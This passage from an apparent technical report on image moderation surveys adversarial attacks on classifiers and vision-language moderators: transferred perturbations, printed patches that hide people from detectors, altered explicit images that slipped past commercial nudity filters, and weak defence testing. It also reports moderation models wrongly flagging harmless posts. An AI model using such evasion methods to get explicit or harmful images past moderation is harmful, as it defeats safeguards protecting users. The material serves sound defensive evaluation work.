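The two kinds differ by degree, and these shares depend on where the researchers drew the line. But when they trained new networks on altered pictures designed to contain only bugs, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. Both kinds of weakness therefore seem to be real, with bugs accounting for most of the smallest changes and shared patterns for most of the larger ones.

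### Limited data and other explanations

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy may be far too small for robust accuracy. The proof covers an artificial problem with two classes, each with examples scattered around a centre. In this problem, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate. A classifier that also withstands changes of bounded size needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the training method. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 picture, so in this model it would need about seven times as many examples.

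The proof applies to data that form two clouds of points, which real photographs do not, and it doesn't carry over to all kinds of data. In a second artificial problem, where every input is either black or white, a simple threshold on each input removed the need for extra examples. The predicted symptom does appear on CIFAR-10, however, where a network trained to resist attacks fitted its attacked training pictures almost perfectly but labelled only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly.

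Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all possible pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures in this set varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about ten. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any picture, so a small change is enough to move the picture into the set. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets had higher robust accuracy, though this correlation does not prove that the size of the sets causes the difference. CLIP's sets were just as large, and they were as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Many moderation classifiers take CLIP's embedding as their input, so they may also be vulnerable to small changes.

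Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples arise because a network stores more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and their overlaps add up to a false signal. In toy networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made the networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. Nobody can yet control the overlap in a full-sized network, so it is untested whether more overlap also makes those networks more vulnerable.

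Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. Much of the disagreement may be about emphasis, since the accounts answer different questions. The sum over many inputs explains why a tiny change is enough, predictive patterns explain why the same change often works on more than one network, and the shortage of data helps explain why the weakness is hard to remove by training.

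### Attacks without access to the model

Calculating a gradient requires the network's weights, which platforms keep secret. An attacker can instead compute a change on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads the target. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to networks learning similar faint regularities from similar photographs, so that a change to those regularities affects both networks. They support this with a comparison of five network designs, in which the designs that learned most from the seemingly mislabelled pictures were also misled most often by transferred attacks.

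Transfer is usually weaker than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, using the same seven-step PGD attack each time:

| Model on which they computed the change | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 87.3% |
| The same design, trained on ordinary pictures | 86.0% |
| A second copy, also trained to resist attacks | 64.2% |
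| The target itself | 50.0% |

An attacker with an ordinary substitute would have gained almost nothing here. But most deployed networks have had no such training and are easier targets. Transfer can also fail between ordinary models. For example, Malèna flagged nearly all the pictures that Yuan and colleagues had computed to deceive Yahoo's nudity model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made small computed changes to explicit pictures, and two commercial nudity detectors flagged none of the altered pictures.

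A service that returns scores gives an attacker more information, because the attacker can compare the scores of slightly different pictures without needing the gradient. On a social network, a user learns only whether a post stayed up, sometimes hours later, and an account that uploads hundreds of near-identical pictures is easy to notice. Platforms that use a publicly available model without retraining it lose most of this protection, because anyone can download the same weights.

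### Object detectors and printed patches

An object detector might seem harder to mislead than a classifier because it makes many predictions per picture instead of one. YOLOv3 makes 10,647 box predictions and keeps those that score above a threshold, so hiding an object means lowering the score of every box that covers it. In 2017 Lu and colleagues reported that stop signs altered to deceive a classifier did not deceive standard detectors. They argued that one fixed change was unlikely to work at all the distances and angles from which a camera records a real object.

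That result concerned changes computed for a different kind of model. An attacker can also compute one for the detector, and can build the varying distances and angles into the calculation. The usual tool is a patch, a change confined to one area of the picture but unlimited in strength within it:

maximise the average, over many pictures and placements, of loss(picture with the patch in that placement)

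The resulting pattern works reasonably well almost anywhere instead of perfectly in one place. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed such a patch on card, and a person who held it in front of their body often disappeared from the output of YOLOv2, a widely used detector. The detector's many candidate boxes gave less protection than one might expect, probably because they all draw on the same feature maps, so one strong disturbance can lower many scores at once. However, a human reviewer would easily notice the patch.

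The study closest to content moderation concerns ad blockers that recognise adverts by their appearance. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) tested seven visual methods, including two object detectors modelled on Sentinel, a project of the company behind Adblock Plus. Sentinel searches screenshots of Facebook for adverts. An attacker controls only part of such a screenshot, so the change has to work whatever other people's content appears around it. The researchers still misled all seven methods with a 100% success rate. For web pages, they also computed a single faint pattern that worked for nearly every combination of site and advert.

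The attack could also make the ad blocker hide harmless content. In one demonstration, a user uploaded an altered picture to Facebook, and the blocker then hid another user's post. A moderation detector that scans whole screenshots or collages might have the same weakness, which would harm users who had altered nothing.

Ad blockers are unusually easy to attack, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge. They run on the user's own computer, where an advertiser can study the model at length, and they have to decide almost instantly. A platform's detector runs on the company's servers and can take longer over a suspicious picture. The study shows that detectors are not inherently immune to adversarial examples, but its success rate doesn't indicate how often such attacks would work on Facebook's or TikTok's systems.

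### Training on attacked pictures

The most widely used defence, adversarial training, turns the attacker's problem into part of the developer's:

```
choose the weights θ that minimise
     the average over training pictures of
          the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause
```

The software runs an attack on each batch of training pictures, using the network's current weights, and then adjusts the weights to label the attacked pictures correctly. It runs a new attack on the next batch using the updated weights. With a seven-step PGD attack, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one, so training requires roughly eight times as much computation.

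Adversarial training has to use a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method and a large bound, the networks learned to recognise that method's typical changes and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class, while larger ones learned to resist it.

Their best CIFAR-10 network labelled 45.8% of test pictures correctly under a 20-step PGD attack with a bound of 8/255, whereas an ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested at this bound fell from 94.78% to zero. Compared with normal training, adversarial training lowered the same design's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, so its error rate rose from 4.8% to 12.7%.

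The protection also fades quickly beyond the size of change used in training. Crawford and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with larger and larger changes:

| Largest change per value | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5/255 | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% |
| 32/255 | 1.4% |

Their attack aimed for one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error at all, so these figures are not comparable with the 45.8% above.

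### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training comes with no proof that a stronger attack will fail, but randomised smoothing offers one for changes up to a limited size. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the original picture barely alters the overall collection of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much.

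Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, no change with an L2 size below *R* can alter the result, where

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28. With noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 90% of the votes, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including those not yet invented. Because the software estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a very high stated probability.

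A radius of 0.32 is small for a picture with 150,528 inputs. Changing every value by one brightness step, as in the linear example, has an L2 size of √150,528 / 255 = 1.52, nearly five times the radius. More noise would extend the guarantee but obscure more of the picture and lower the network's accuracy. Noise of 0.25 already amounts to 64 brightness steps. Running 1,000 noisy copies takes 1,000 times the computation of one check, which would be practical for a few disputed pictures but hardly for every upload.

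The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same. If the network mistakes a medical photograph for pornography in 90% of the noisy copies, the method certifies the wrong label.

### Cleaning the picture, and testing the defence fairly

Other defences try to remove the computed change before the picture reaches the network, by smoothing the picture, compressing it or redrawing it with another model. Some changes are fragile enough for this to work. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour shifts to two sets of attacked pictures. When the attack exploited only the quirks of one network, 85.7% of the pictures regained their correct label. With a standard PGD attack, which mostly exploits patterns shared across networks, only 4.5% did.

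Cleaning can look far more effective than it is if the tester computes the attack against the network alone and adds the cleaning step afterwards. An attacker who knows about the step would include it in the calculation and maximise loss(clean(x + δ)). The same applies to any other defence, so a fair test needs an attack adapted to that defence.

Even an attack on the complete system can fail for the wrong reason. Suppose that a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16:

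| Value in the picture | Value after rounding |
|---|---|
| 100 | 96 |
| 103 | 96 |
| 105 | 112 |

Raising a value from 100 to 101 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. A tester who runs only PGD will therefore report excellent robust accuracy. Yet raising a value from 103 to 105 shifts the rounded value by 16, so a small change may do more damage than it did without rounding. An adapted attack replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or uses a search that needs no gradient.

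Researchers have broken many published defences in this way, including several whose designers had tried to test them with adapted attacks. RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended image classifiers, therefore excludes designs that only make gradients useless. It tests the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, one of which works without gradients. Using the same attacks makes the results comparable, although an attack tailored to one model may still lower that model's score.

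### What robustness costs

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares ordinary classifiers with the 186 models in RobustBench, which are the most robust models for three sets of photographs under L∞ bounds. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Photographs | Bound | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
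| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry's network, even though the new figure was measured against a tougher set of attacks. The last column overstates how much accuracy a classifier loses by being made robust, because the best ordinary classifiers often have stronger designs. When Bunzel compared each ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the average loss was 8.5 points instead of 17.9. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so there may be better ones that nobody has entered.

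More computing power alone is unlikely to make classifiers as robust as humans. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas to 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 and used them to predict that reaching human robustness with current methods would take thousands of years on a leading supercomputer.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many pictures are under attack. Suppose that a platform chooses between the two ImageNet classifiers in the table, and that the ordinary one gets every attacked picture wrong. If a share *a* of the pictures carries an attack, the two are equally accurate when

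91.0 × (1 − *a*) = 78.8 × (1 − *a*) + 62.1 × *a*

which gives *a* = 0.16. The robust classifier makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than about 16% of the pictures. Yuan and colleagues found one visibly altered advert per 930 images on Tieba and Weibo, and no computed adversarial examples at all.

A platform has to consider more than overall accuracy, because a successful attack may let the same forbidden picture through thousands of times. It could also run the ordinary classifier on everything and use the robust one as a second check on accounts it already suspects. But the calculation explains why a company might reasonably leave its main filter without adversarial training despite knowing about the weakness. These results are for everyday objects, and the balance between accuracy and robustness could be different for a filter with two labels instead of 1,000.

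### Changes outside the bound

Under a bound of 4/255, no pixel value can change by more than four steps out of 255. Many changes that look harmless far exceed this. If a picture contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along the edge by 255 steps, more than 60 times the bound. A guarantee for changes of up to four steps therefore does not cover a one-pixel shift, let alone a rotation or a sticker. Adversarial training may help with some of these changes, but developers have to test each one separately.

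Robust networks can also disagree with people about pictures that don't look tampered with. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures to which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers gave conflicting labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture.

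The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average for the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because each picture set two of them against each other, so whichever label a person chose, one classifier matched the choice and the other did not. The experiment could still show whether any one classifier consistently matched people's choices, and none did.

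Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary uploads. But all 17 had ranked among the ImageNet models most resistant to faint changes, and they still did not categorise pictures as people do.

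## Whether vision-language models remove these limits

An operator can put a platform's written rules in the prompt of a vision-language model (VLM), add the uploaded picture and its caption, and ask whether the post breaks any of the rules. Changing a rule then means editing the prompt instead of labelling thousands of pictures and retraining a classifier.

The answer can still come with a score. A VLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, and *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a family of moderation VLMs, uses the probabilities of two words:

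score for "unsafe" = p("unsafe") / (p("unsafe") + p("safe"))

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75, and the platform can set a threshold as it would for a CNN. In one mode, SingGuard accepts a confident first answer, but if the first answer is not confident, it checks the picture against each rule in writing before answering again.

A VLM can also cover more subjects. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, tested moderation models on sets of pictures that each contained one kind of unsafe content. These are some of the accuracies:

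| Model | Pornography | Weapons | Smoking | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (CNN) | 43.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LAION's classifier (CLIP) | 85.2% | 0% | 1.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o (general VLM) | 93.2% | 82.8% | 93.7% | 87.2% |
| LlavaGuard-34B (moderation VLM) | 92.1% | 0% | 91.1% | 21.0% |
| SafeVision-8B (moderation VLM) | 95.1% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 88.6% |

NudeNet has no output for weapons, so it could not detect them. LlavaGuard accepts text and still scored zero, which suggests that training on one set of categories can also limit what a VLM detects. The zeros also imply that these image sets contained hardly any harmless pictures, so the test gives little information about false alarms.

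### Time and money

When Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. At that rate, a million uploads would cost $20,000 and take about five weeks if the model processed them one at a time.

Smaller VLMs are much faster than larger ones such as GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues measured 0.034 seconds per picture for NudeNet and 5.0 seconds for GPT-4o. SafeVision-8B took 0.065 seconds when it returned only a label and 0.313 seconds when it also wrote an explanation.

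A platform can also run a cheap classifier on every picture and send only those classified with low confidence to a VLM. If these made up 5% of a million uploads, the cost of using GPT-4V would fall from $20,000 to $1,000. But, as with human review, pictures that the classifier got wrong with high confidence would never reach the VLM.

### UnsafeBench

UnsafeBench, a benchmark by Qu and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of model. It contains 10,146 images, 4,048 of them unsafe, in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's content policy. The researchers found the images by searching for 158 phrases, such as "Confederate flag", in a collection of web images and in Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The safe and unsafe images came from the same searches, so they are harder to tell apart than safe and unsafe images in ordinary uploads.

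The labels may be more reliable than they first appeared. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 quoted earlier for agreement between annotators comes from the 2024 version of the paper. The final version, published in 2025, reports 0.697 for the same number of images, with 78% of the annotations in agreement.

Qu and colleagues tested five conventional classifiers and three VLMs: GPT-4V and two smaller open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Each VLM judged every image with three different prompts, and the majority decided. The wording mattered, since GPT-4V's overall F1 score was 0.61 with a prompt that only asked whether the image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with prompts that defined "unsafe". The table compares GPT-4V's F1 scores with those of the best conventional classifier in each category:

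| Category | Best conventional classifier | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.785 (Stable Diffusion's filter) | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 (Q16) | 0.839 |
| Deception | 0.652 (Q16) | 0.673 |
| Violence | 0.648 (Q16) | 0.738 |
| Political | 0.600 (MultiHeaded) | 0.780 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 (Q16) | 0.780 |
| Hate | 0.533 (Q16) | 0.423 |
| Health | 0.498 (Q16) | 0.492 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 (Q16) | 0.590 |
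| Harassment | 0.475 (Q16) | 0.681 |
| Spam | none covers it | 0.537 |

GPT-4V led in most categories, but the smaller VLMs scored only 0.55 and 0.56 overall, while a pair of conventional classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, scored 0.665 on the categories they cover.

Hateful images were difficult for every model to classify. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for Q16, but it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. These rates and the F1 scores imply about five harmless images for every hateful one, so roughly seven in ten of GPT-4V's hate flags were wrong. Both models missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed tattooed swastikas or a well-known antisemitic caricature.

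### AI-generated images

Any filter trained on photographs faces a distribution shift when it classifies AI-generated images. On sexual images, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 for web images to 0.727 for AI-generated ones, and that of LAION's classifier fell from 0.783 to 0.678. The score of MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated images, rose from 0.692 to 0.815. GPT-4V's score fell slightly on sexual images, from 0.866 to 0.827, but on hateful images it fell from 0.556 to 0.254.

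The differences in these comparisons could have several causes. The two collections show different scenes, and 44% of the AI-generated images are unsafe compared with 36% of the web images, which affects F1 even if a model's error rates stay the same. Qu and colleagues therefore examined the misclassified images and found that many of the AI-generated ones either looked like paintings or were grids of small pictures.

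To test these features, they took real photographs that NudeNet, LAION's classifier or Q16 had labelled correctly. They used an image generator to make each one look like an oil painting, at six strengths, and also made versions that were grids of several pictures. After discarding cases in which the editing had changed the content, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The three classifiers generally made more mistakes when the style was stronger or the grid held more pictures.

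The test is small, and because every original started out correctly labelled, accuracy could only fall. A grid also shrinks each picture, so the loss of detail may matter as much as the layout. The researchers did not run this test on the VLMs.

### Are VLMs harder to deceive?

Qu and colleagues also attacked seven of the models with computed changes to the images of at most about 2.6 brightness steps out of 255. They left out GPT-4V because its weights are secret. For each model they drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, and repeated the draw three times. The table shows the share of web images that each model still classified correctly. The last two columns give the average as published and the average without random noise.

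| Model | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | PGD | DeepFool | Average | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 29.9% | 6.6% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 100% | 60.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 41.3% | 21.7% |
| Q16 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 41.7% | 22.3% |
| LAION's classifier | 99.9% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% | 34.2% |
| MultiHeaded | 100% | 70.7% | 0.1% | 32.1% | 50.7% | 34.3% |
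| InstructBLIP (VLM) | 99.5% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 16.3% | 56.3% | 41.9% |
| LLaVA (VLM) | 94.5% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 72.5% | 65.1% |

The researchers conclude that VLMs are the most robust and that building on a large pretrained model such as CLIP helps. But the published averages overstate every model's robustness. They include random noise, which at this size changes almost nothing, whereas a determined attacker would choose the most effective method. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), all five conventional classifiers fell to 0.2% or less, and CLIP offered no useful protection.

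The VLMs' results under PGD look suspicious. PGD should be much stronger than the single-step fast gradient sign method, and it was against the conventional classifiers, but it lowered LLaVA's accuracy by only seven points more. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, did more damage to both VLMs than PGD did, although PGD was stronger against all five conventional classifiers.

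One possible reason is that the researchers attacked the VLMs with a different objective. For a conventional classifier, they raised the loss for the correct label. For a VLM, they tried to make one particular wrong answer more likely, and a separate language model then sorted the VLM's reply into safe, unsafe or unclear. The attack could therefore make the target answer more likely without changing the final label. LLaVA also gets its visual information from CLIP, so it probably inherits some of CLIP's weakness. The VLMs may still be somewhat more robust, but an attack designed for them would probably lower their scores.

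The results for PerspectiveVision, a version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues trained on UnsafeBench, also need confirmation with a stronger attack, because they are so good for a model with ordinary training. It kept 92.6% of its correct answers under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool, although its training set contained no attacked images. The most robust ImageNet classifiers reach about 62% after training designed to resist attacks, though they must distinguish far more classes and the attacks on them are allowed to change the images more.

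The evidence that PerspectiveVision copes with unfamiliar pictures is better. The researchers compared it with a small classifier that they trained on the same images using CLIP's features:

| Model | F1, UnsafeBench test images | F1, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on CLIP | 0.859 | 0.771 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4V, without this training | 0.717 | 0.830 |

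The small classifier cost much less to run and did slightly better on pictures like those in its training set, but the vision-language model did better on pictures from other sources.

### Newer models, and scores that disagree

The VLMs in UnsafeBench date from 2023, so newer results matter more for a platform choosing a model today. *SingGuard* reports these F1 scores for models that received only the picture and the rules:

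| Model | UnsafeBench | Pornography | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

GPT-5.1 scored 0.54 on UnsafeBench, while the much older GPT-4V scored 0.71 in the original study. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be worse at recognising what a picture shows. The two studies used different prompts and stated the rules differently, and Alecci and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some UnsafeBench labels may be wrong or may not match moderation systems' policies.

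Published scores for the same model can differ enormously. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, also tested moderation VLMs on UnsafeBench, a month after *SingGuard* appeared:

| Model | F1 in *SingGuard* | F1 in Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.39 to 0.48, depending on size |

A platform should therefore test candidate models on its own pictures with its own prompt. Another reason to test them is that the SingGuard and PolicyShiftGuard papers each report the best average for their own model.

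Vision-language models are still weak at detecting hateful images. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM, SafeGuard-VL, that scored 0.89 on UnsafeBench's sexual images but only 0.51 on its hateful ones, no better than Q16's 0.53. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI image editors, which are not moderation services but also have to decide which pictures to refuse. OpenAI's editor accepted 60.4% of safe pictures in the sexual category and 14.8% of unsafe ones. In the hate category it accepted 65.9% of safe pictures and 68.1% of unsafe ones, so it did not usefully distinguish between them.

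The best vision-language models now perform almost as well as people on the Hateful Memes test, where the caption is part of the picture. Longer exchanges are harder for them. *LLaVAShield* (2025) tested models on conversations in which the harm could come from the images and several messages together. In one of its two tests, Llama Guard 4 found only 7.65% of the violations, although everything it flagged was a real violation.

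### Following a rule that has changed

A VLM given a new policy may still apply the one it learned in training. Song and colleagues tested this with 265 images and 28 policies. For example, one policy allows nudity in medical or educational pictures, while a policy for families prohibits all nudity. Nearly all the images break the rules in some test cases and comply in others.

The policy shift score uses pairs of cases with the same image and opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A classifier that ignores the policy scores zero, because it gives both cases the same answer, and random guessing would score about 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

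| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 |
| People | 89.0% | not reported | not reported |

Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 scored far below chance, so they must have given the same answer to both items in most pairs. In this respect they behaved much like conventional classifiers, even though the prompt included the policy. The general-purpose models did better, and stronger ones have been released since.

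PolicyShiftGuard's developers made the benchmark on which it leads, and half of the test cases use the kinds of policy on which they trained it. On the other half, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate (78.3% against 69.9%), though PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher policy shift score. The benchmark's correct answers also depend partly on AI, because three multimodal models described each image and software applied the rules to their descriptions. Human reviewers approved 95% of the sample they checked.

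The training method explains much of PolicyShiftGuard's success. Song and colleagues trained it on matched pairs, in which the same picture is allowed under one policy and prohibited under another, and penalised it unless the stricter policy produced a clearly higher "unsafe" score. Without that penalty, its average F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Training it to write out its reasoning lowered it from 76.9 to 64.6. Reasoning raised the policy shift score of one general model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased its time per picture from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds.

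Piao and colleagues show that ordinary training can leave a VLM unable to adapt to a different policy. They used an image editor to remove the harmful part of unsafe pictures, for example by turning a weapon into a camera, and had people label about 60 pairs of original and edited images under five policies. The loosest policy allows everything and the strictest prohibits even a kiss. A VLM trained in the usual way on the loosest policy scored 100% under that policy and zero under the other four, because it had learned to answer "safe" under every policy.

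Existing moderation models had a milder form of the problem. QwenGuard-7B, from the LlavaGuard project, scored 84.6 on that project's own test, compared with 57.1 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Under the five policies, QwenGuard scored lower than the general model, 32.8 to 48.7. The policies at either extreme are deliberately odd, so these scores probably understate how well the models would handle a small change to a real platform's rules.

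### Which limits come from convolution

Few of the limits of CNN classifiers come from convolution itself. The table separates the design of the network from the other causes:

| Limit | Main cause | What a VLM changes |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few categories | A fixed list of outputs | Accepts new categories in words, with uneven results |
| No caption or policy | Image-only input | Accepts both, but may not follow them |
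| Labels that change when a picture moves by a pixel | Skipped positions in a CNN; a similar weakness in CLIP | Nothing certain, since many VLMs use CLIP or similar image models |
| Reliance on local detail | Training data and method, and partly the design | Probably less reliance, if CLIP is a guide |
| Errors on unfamiliar pictures | Differences between training and use | Often fewer errors, but not in every category |
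| Errors after small computed changes | Shared by all the learned image models tested | Possibly fewer, but the tests may have been weak |
| Disputed labels | Disagreement among people | Nothing, unless people write a clearer rule |

Sensitivity to pixel shifts is the clearest example of a fault that follows from how CNNs work, yet OpenCLIP, which has a different design, was about as sensitive to them as a ResNet-50. Visible alterations also remain a problem, for example for OpenAI's GPT-4o-based moderation service.

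The argument about identical pictures still applies when two posts have the same image, caption and policy. A VLM could have read the Houston father's messages with the paediatrician only if Google had given it access to them.

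## Error rates on real platforms

As the calculation for Malèna showed, a detector that does well on a test set in which half the pictures are violations can be wrong about most of the pictures it flags on a social network, where nearly every upload is harmless. A platform also receives kinds of pictures that the test set lacks and sets its own threshold for flagging them. It connects the model to other software and to human reviewers, who can correct errors or add new ones.

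### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose that a platform receives a billion images, of which one in 10,000 breaks its rules. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless images:

```
violating images            1,000,000,000 / 10,000    =      100,000
harmless images             the rest                  =  999,900,000

violating images flagged    95% of 100,000            =       95,000
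harmless images flagged     0.1% of 999,900,000       =      999,900
precision                   95,000 / 1,094,900        =     about 9%
```

More than nine in ten flags are wrong, although the classifier gives the right answer for 99.9% of all images. (A program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.) The precision of the same classifier depends heavily on how common violations are:

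| Share of images that violate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many test sets | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

If one image in 10,000 is a violation, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless image in 95,000, instead of one in 1,000, to reach 90% precision at the same recall. A benchmark of 10,000 images is too small to measure a rate that low.

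A second check helps a great deal. Say that a slower model re-examines every flagged image and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. People then review what remains and confirm 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones:

| After | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 95,000 | 999,900 | 9% | 95% |
| The second model | 85,500 | 49,995 | 63% | 86% |
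| Human review | 81,225 | 2,500 | 97% | 81% |

The second model also makes human review practical. At 30 seconds per image, reviewers would need about 9,100 hours to check all the classifier's flags, but about 1,100 to check only those the second model confirms. However, each check wrongly clears some violations, so the number missed rises from 5,000 to 18,775.

The 5% figures are the most doubtful part of this example. The only harmless images the second model receives are those the first has already misclassified, and if it was trained on similar data, it may misclassify them too. People are a more independent check, since Li, Klein and colleagues found that models and people tend to fail on different pictures. But the fathers who photographed their sons for a doctor lost their Google accounts even after human review, because the reviewers, like the software, lacked the context.

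### One mistake in a thousand, or one in ten

Meta has published its mistaken removals both as a share of everything people posted and as a share of everything it removed. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people posted hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, counts more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

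According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of the first half of 2026. These figures are far above the 9% in the example, partly because they cover the content Meta finally acted on, not a classifier's first flags.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company calculates its precision figure. People label a sample of the posts that Meta acted on. In some cases, two people label each post and a third settles disagreements. The figure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions and combines automated decisions with human ones and pictures with text. It is therefore useful for judging Meta's enforcement as a whole, but not as an error rate for any image model.

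A quarterly average can also obscure a brief rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

### Why missed content is hard to count

Measuring precision is fairly easy because a company knows which posts it removed. Missed violations are harder to count because they are scattered among everything it left up. In the example of a billion images, the classifier alone misses 5,000 violations among 998.9 million unflagged images, or about one in 200,000. Reviewers who labelled a random million of those images would find five on average. If they mistook even one harmless image in 10,000 for a violation, they would also wrongly flag about 100.

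Reviewers would find more missed violations per hour if they sampled more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold. But the platform would learn little about violations that scored very low, such as a kind of image the model never learned to recognise.

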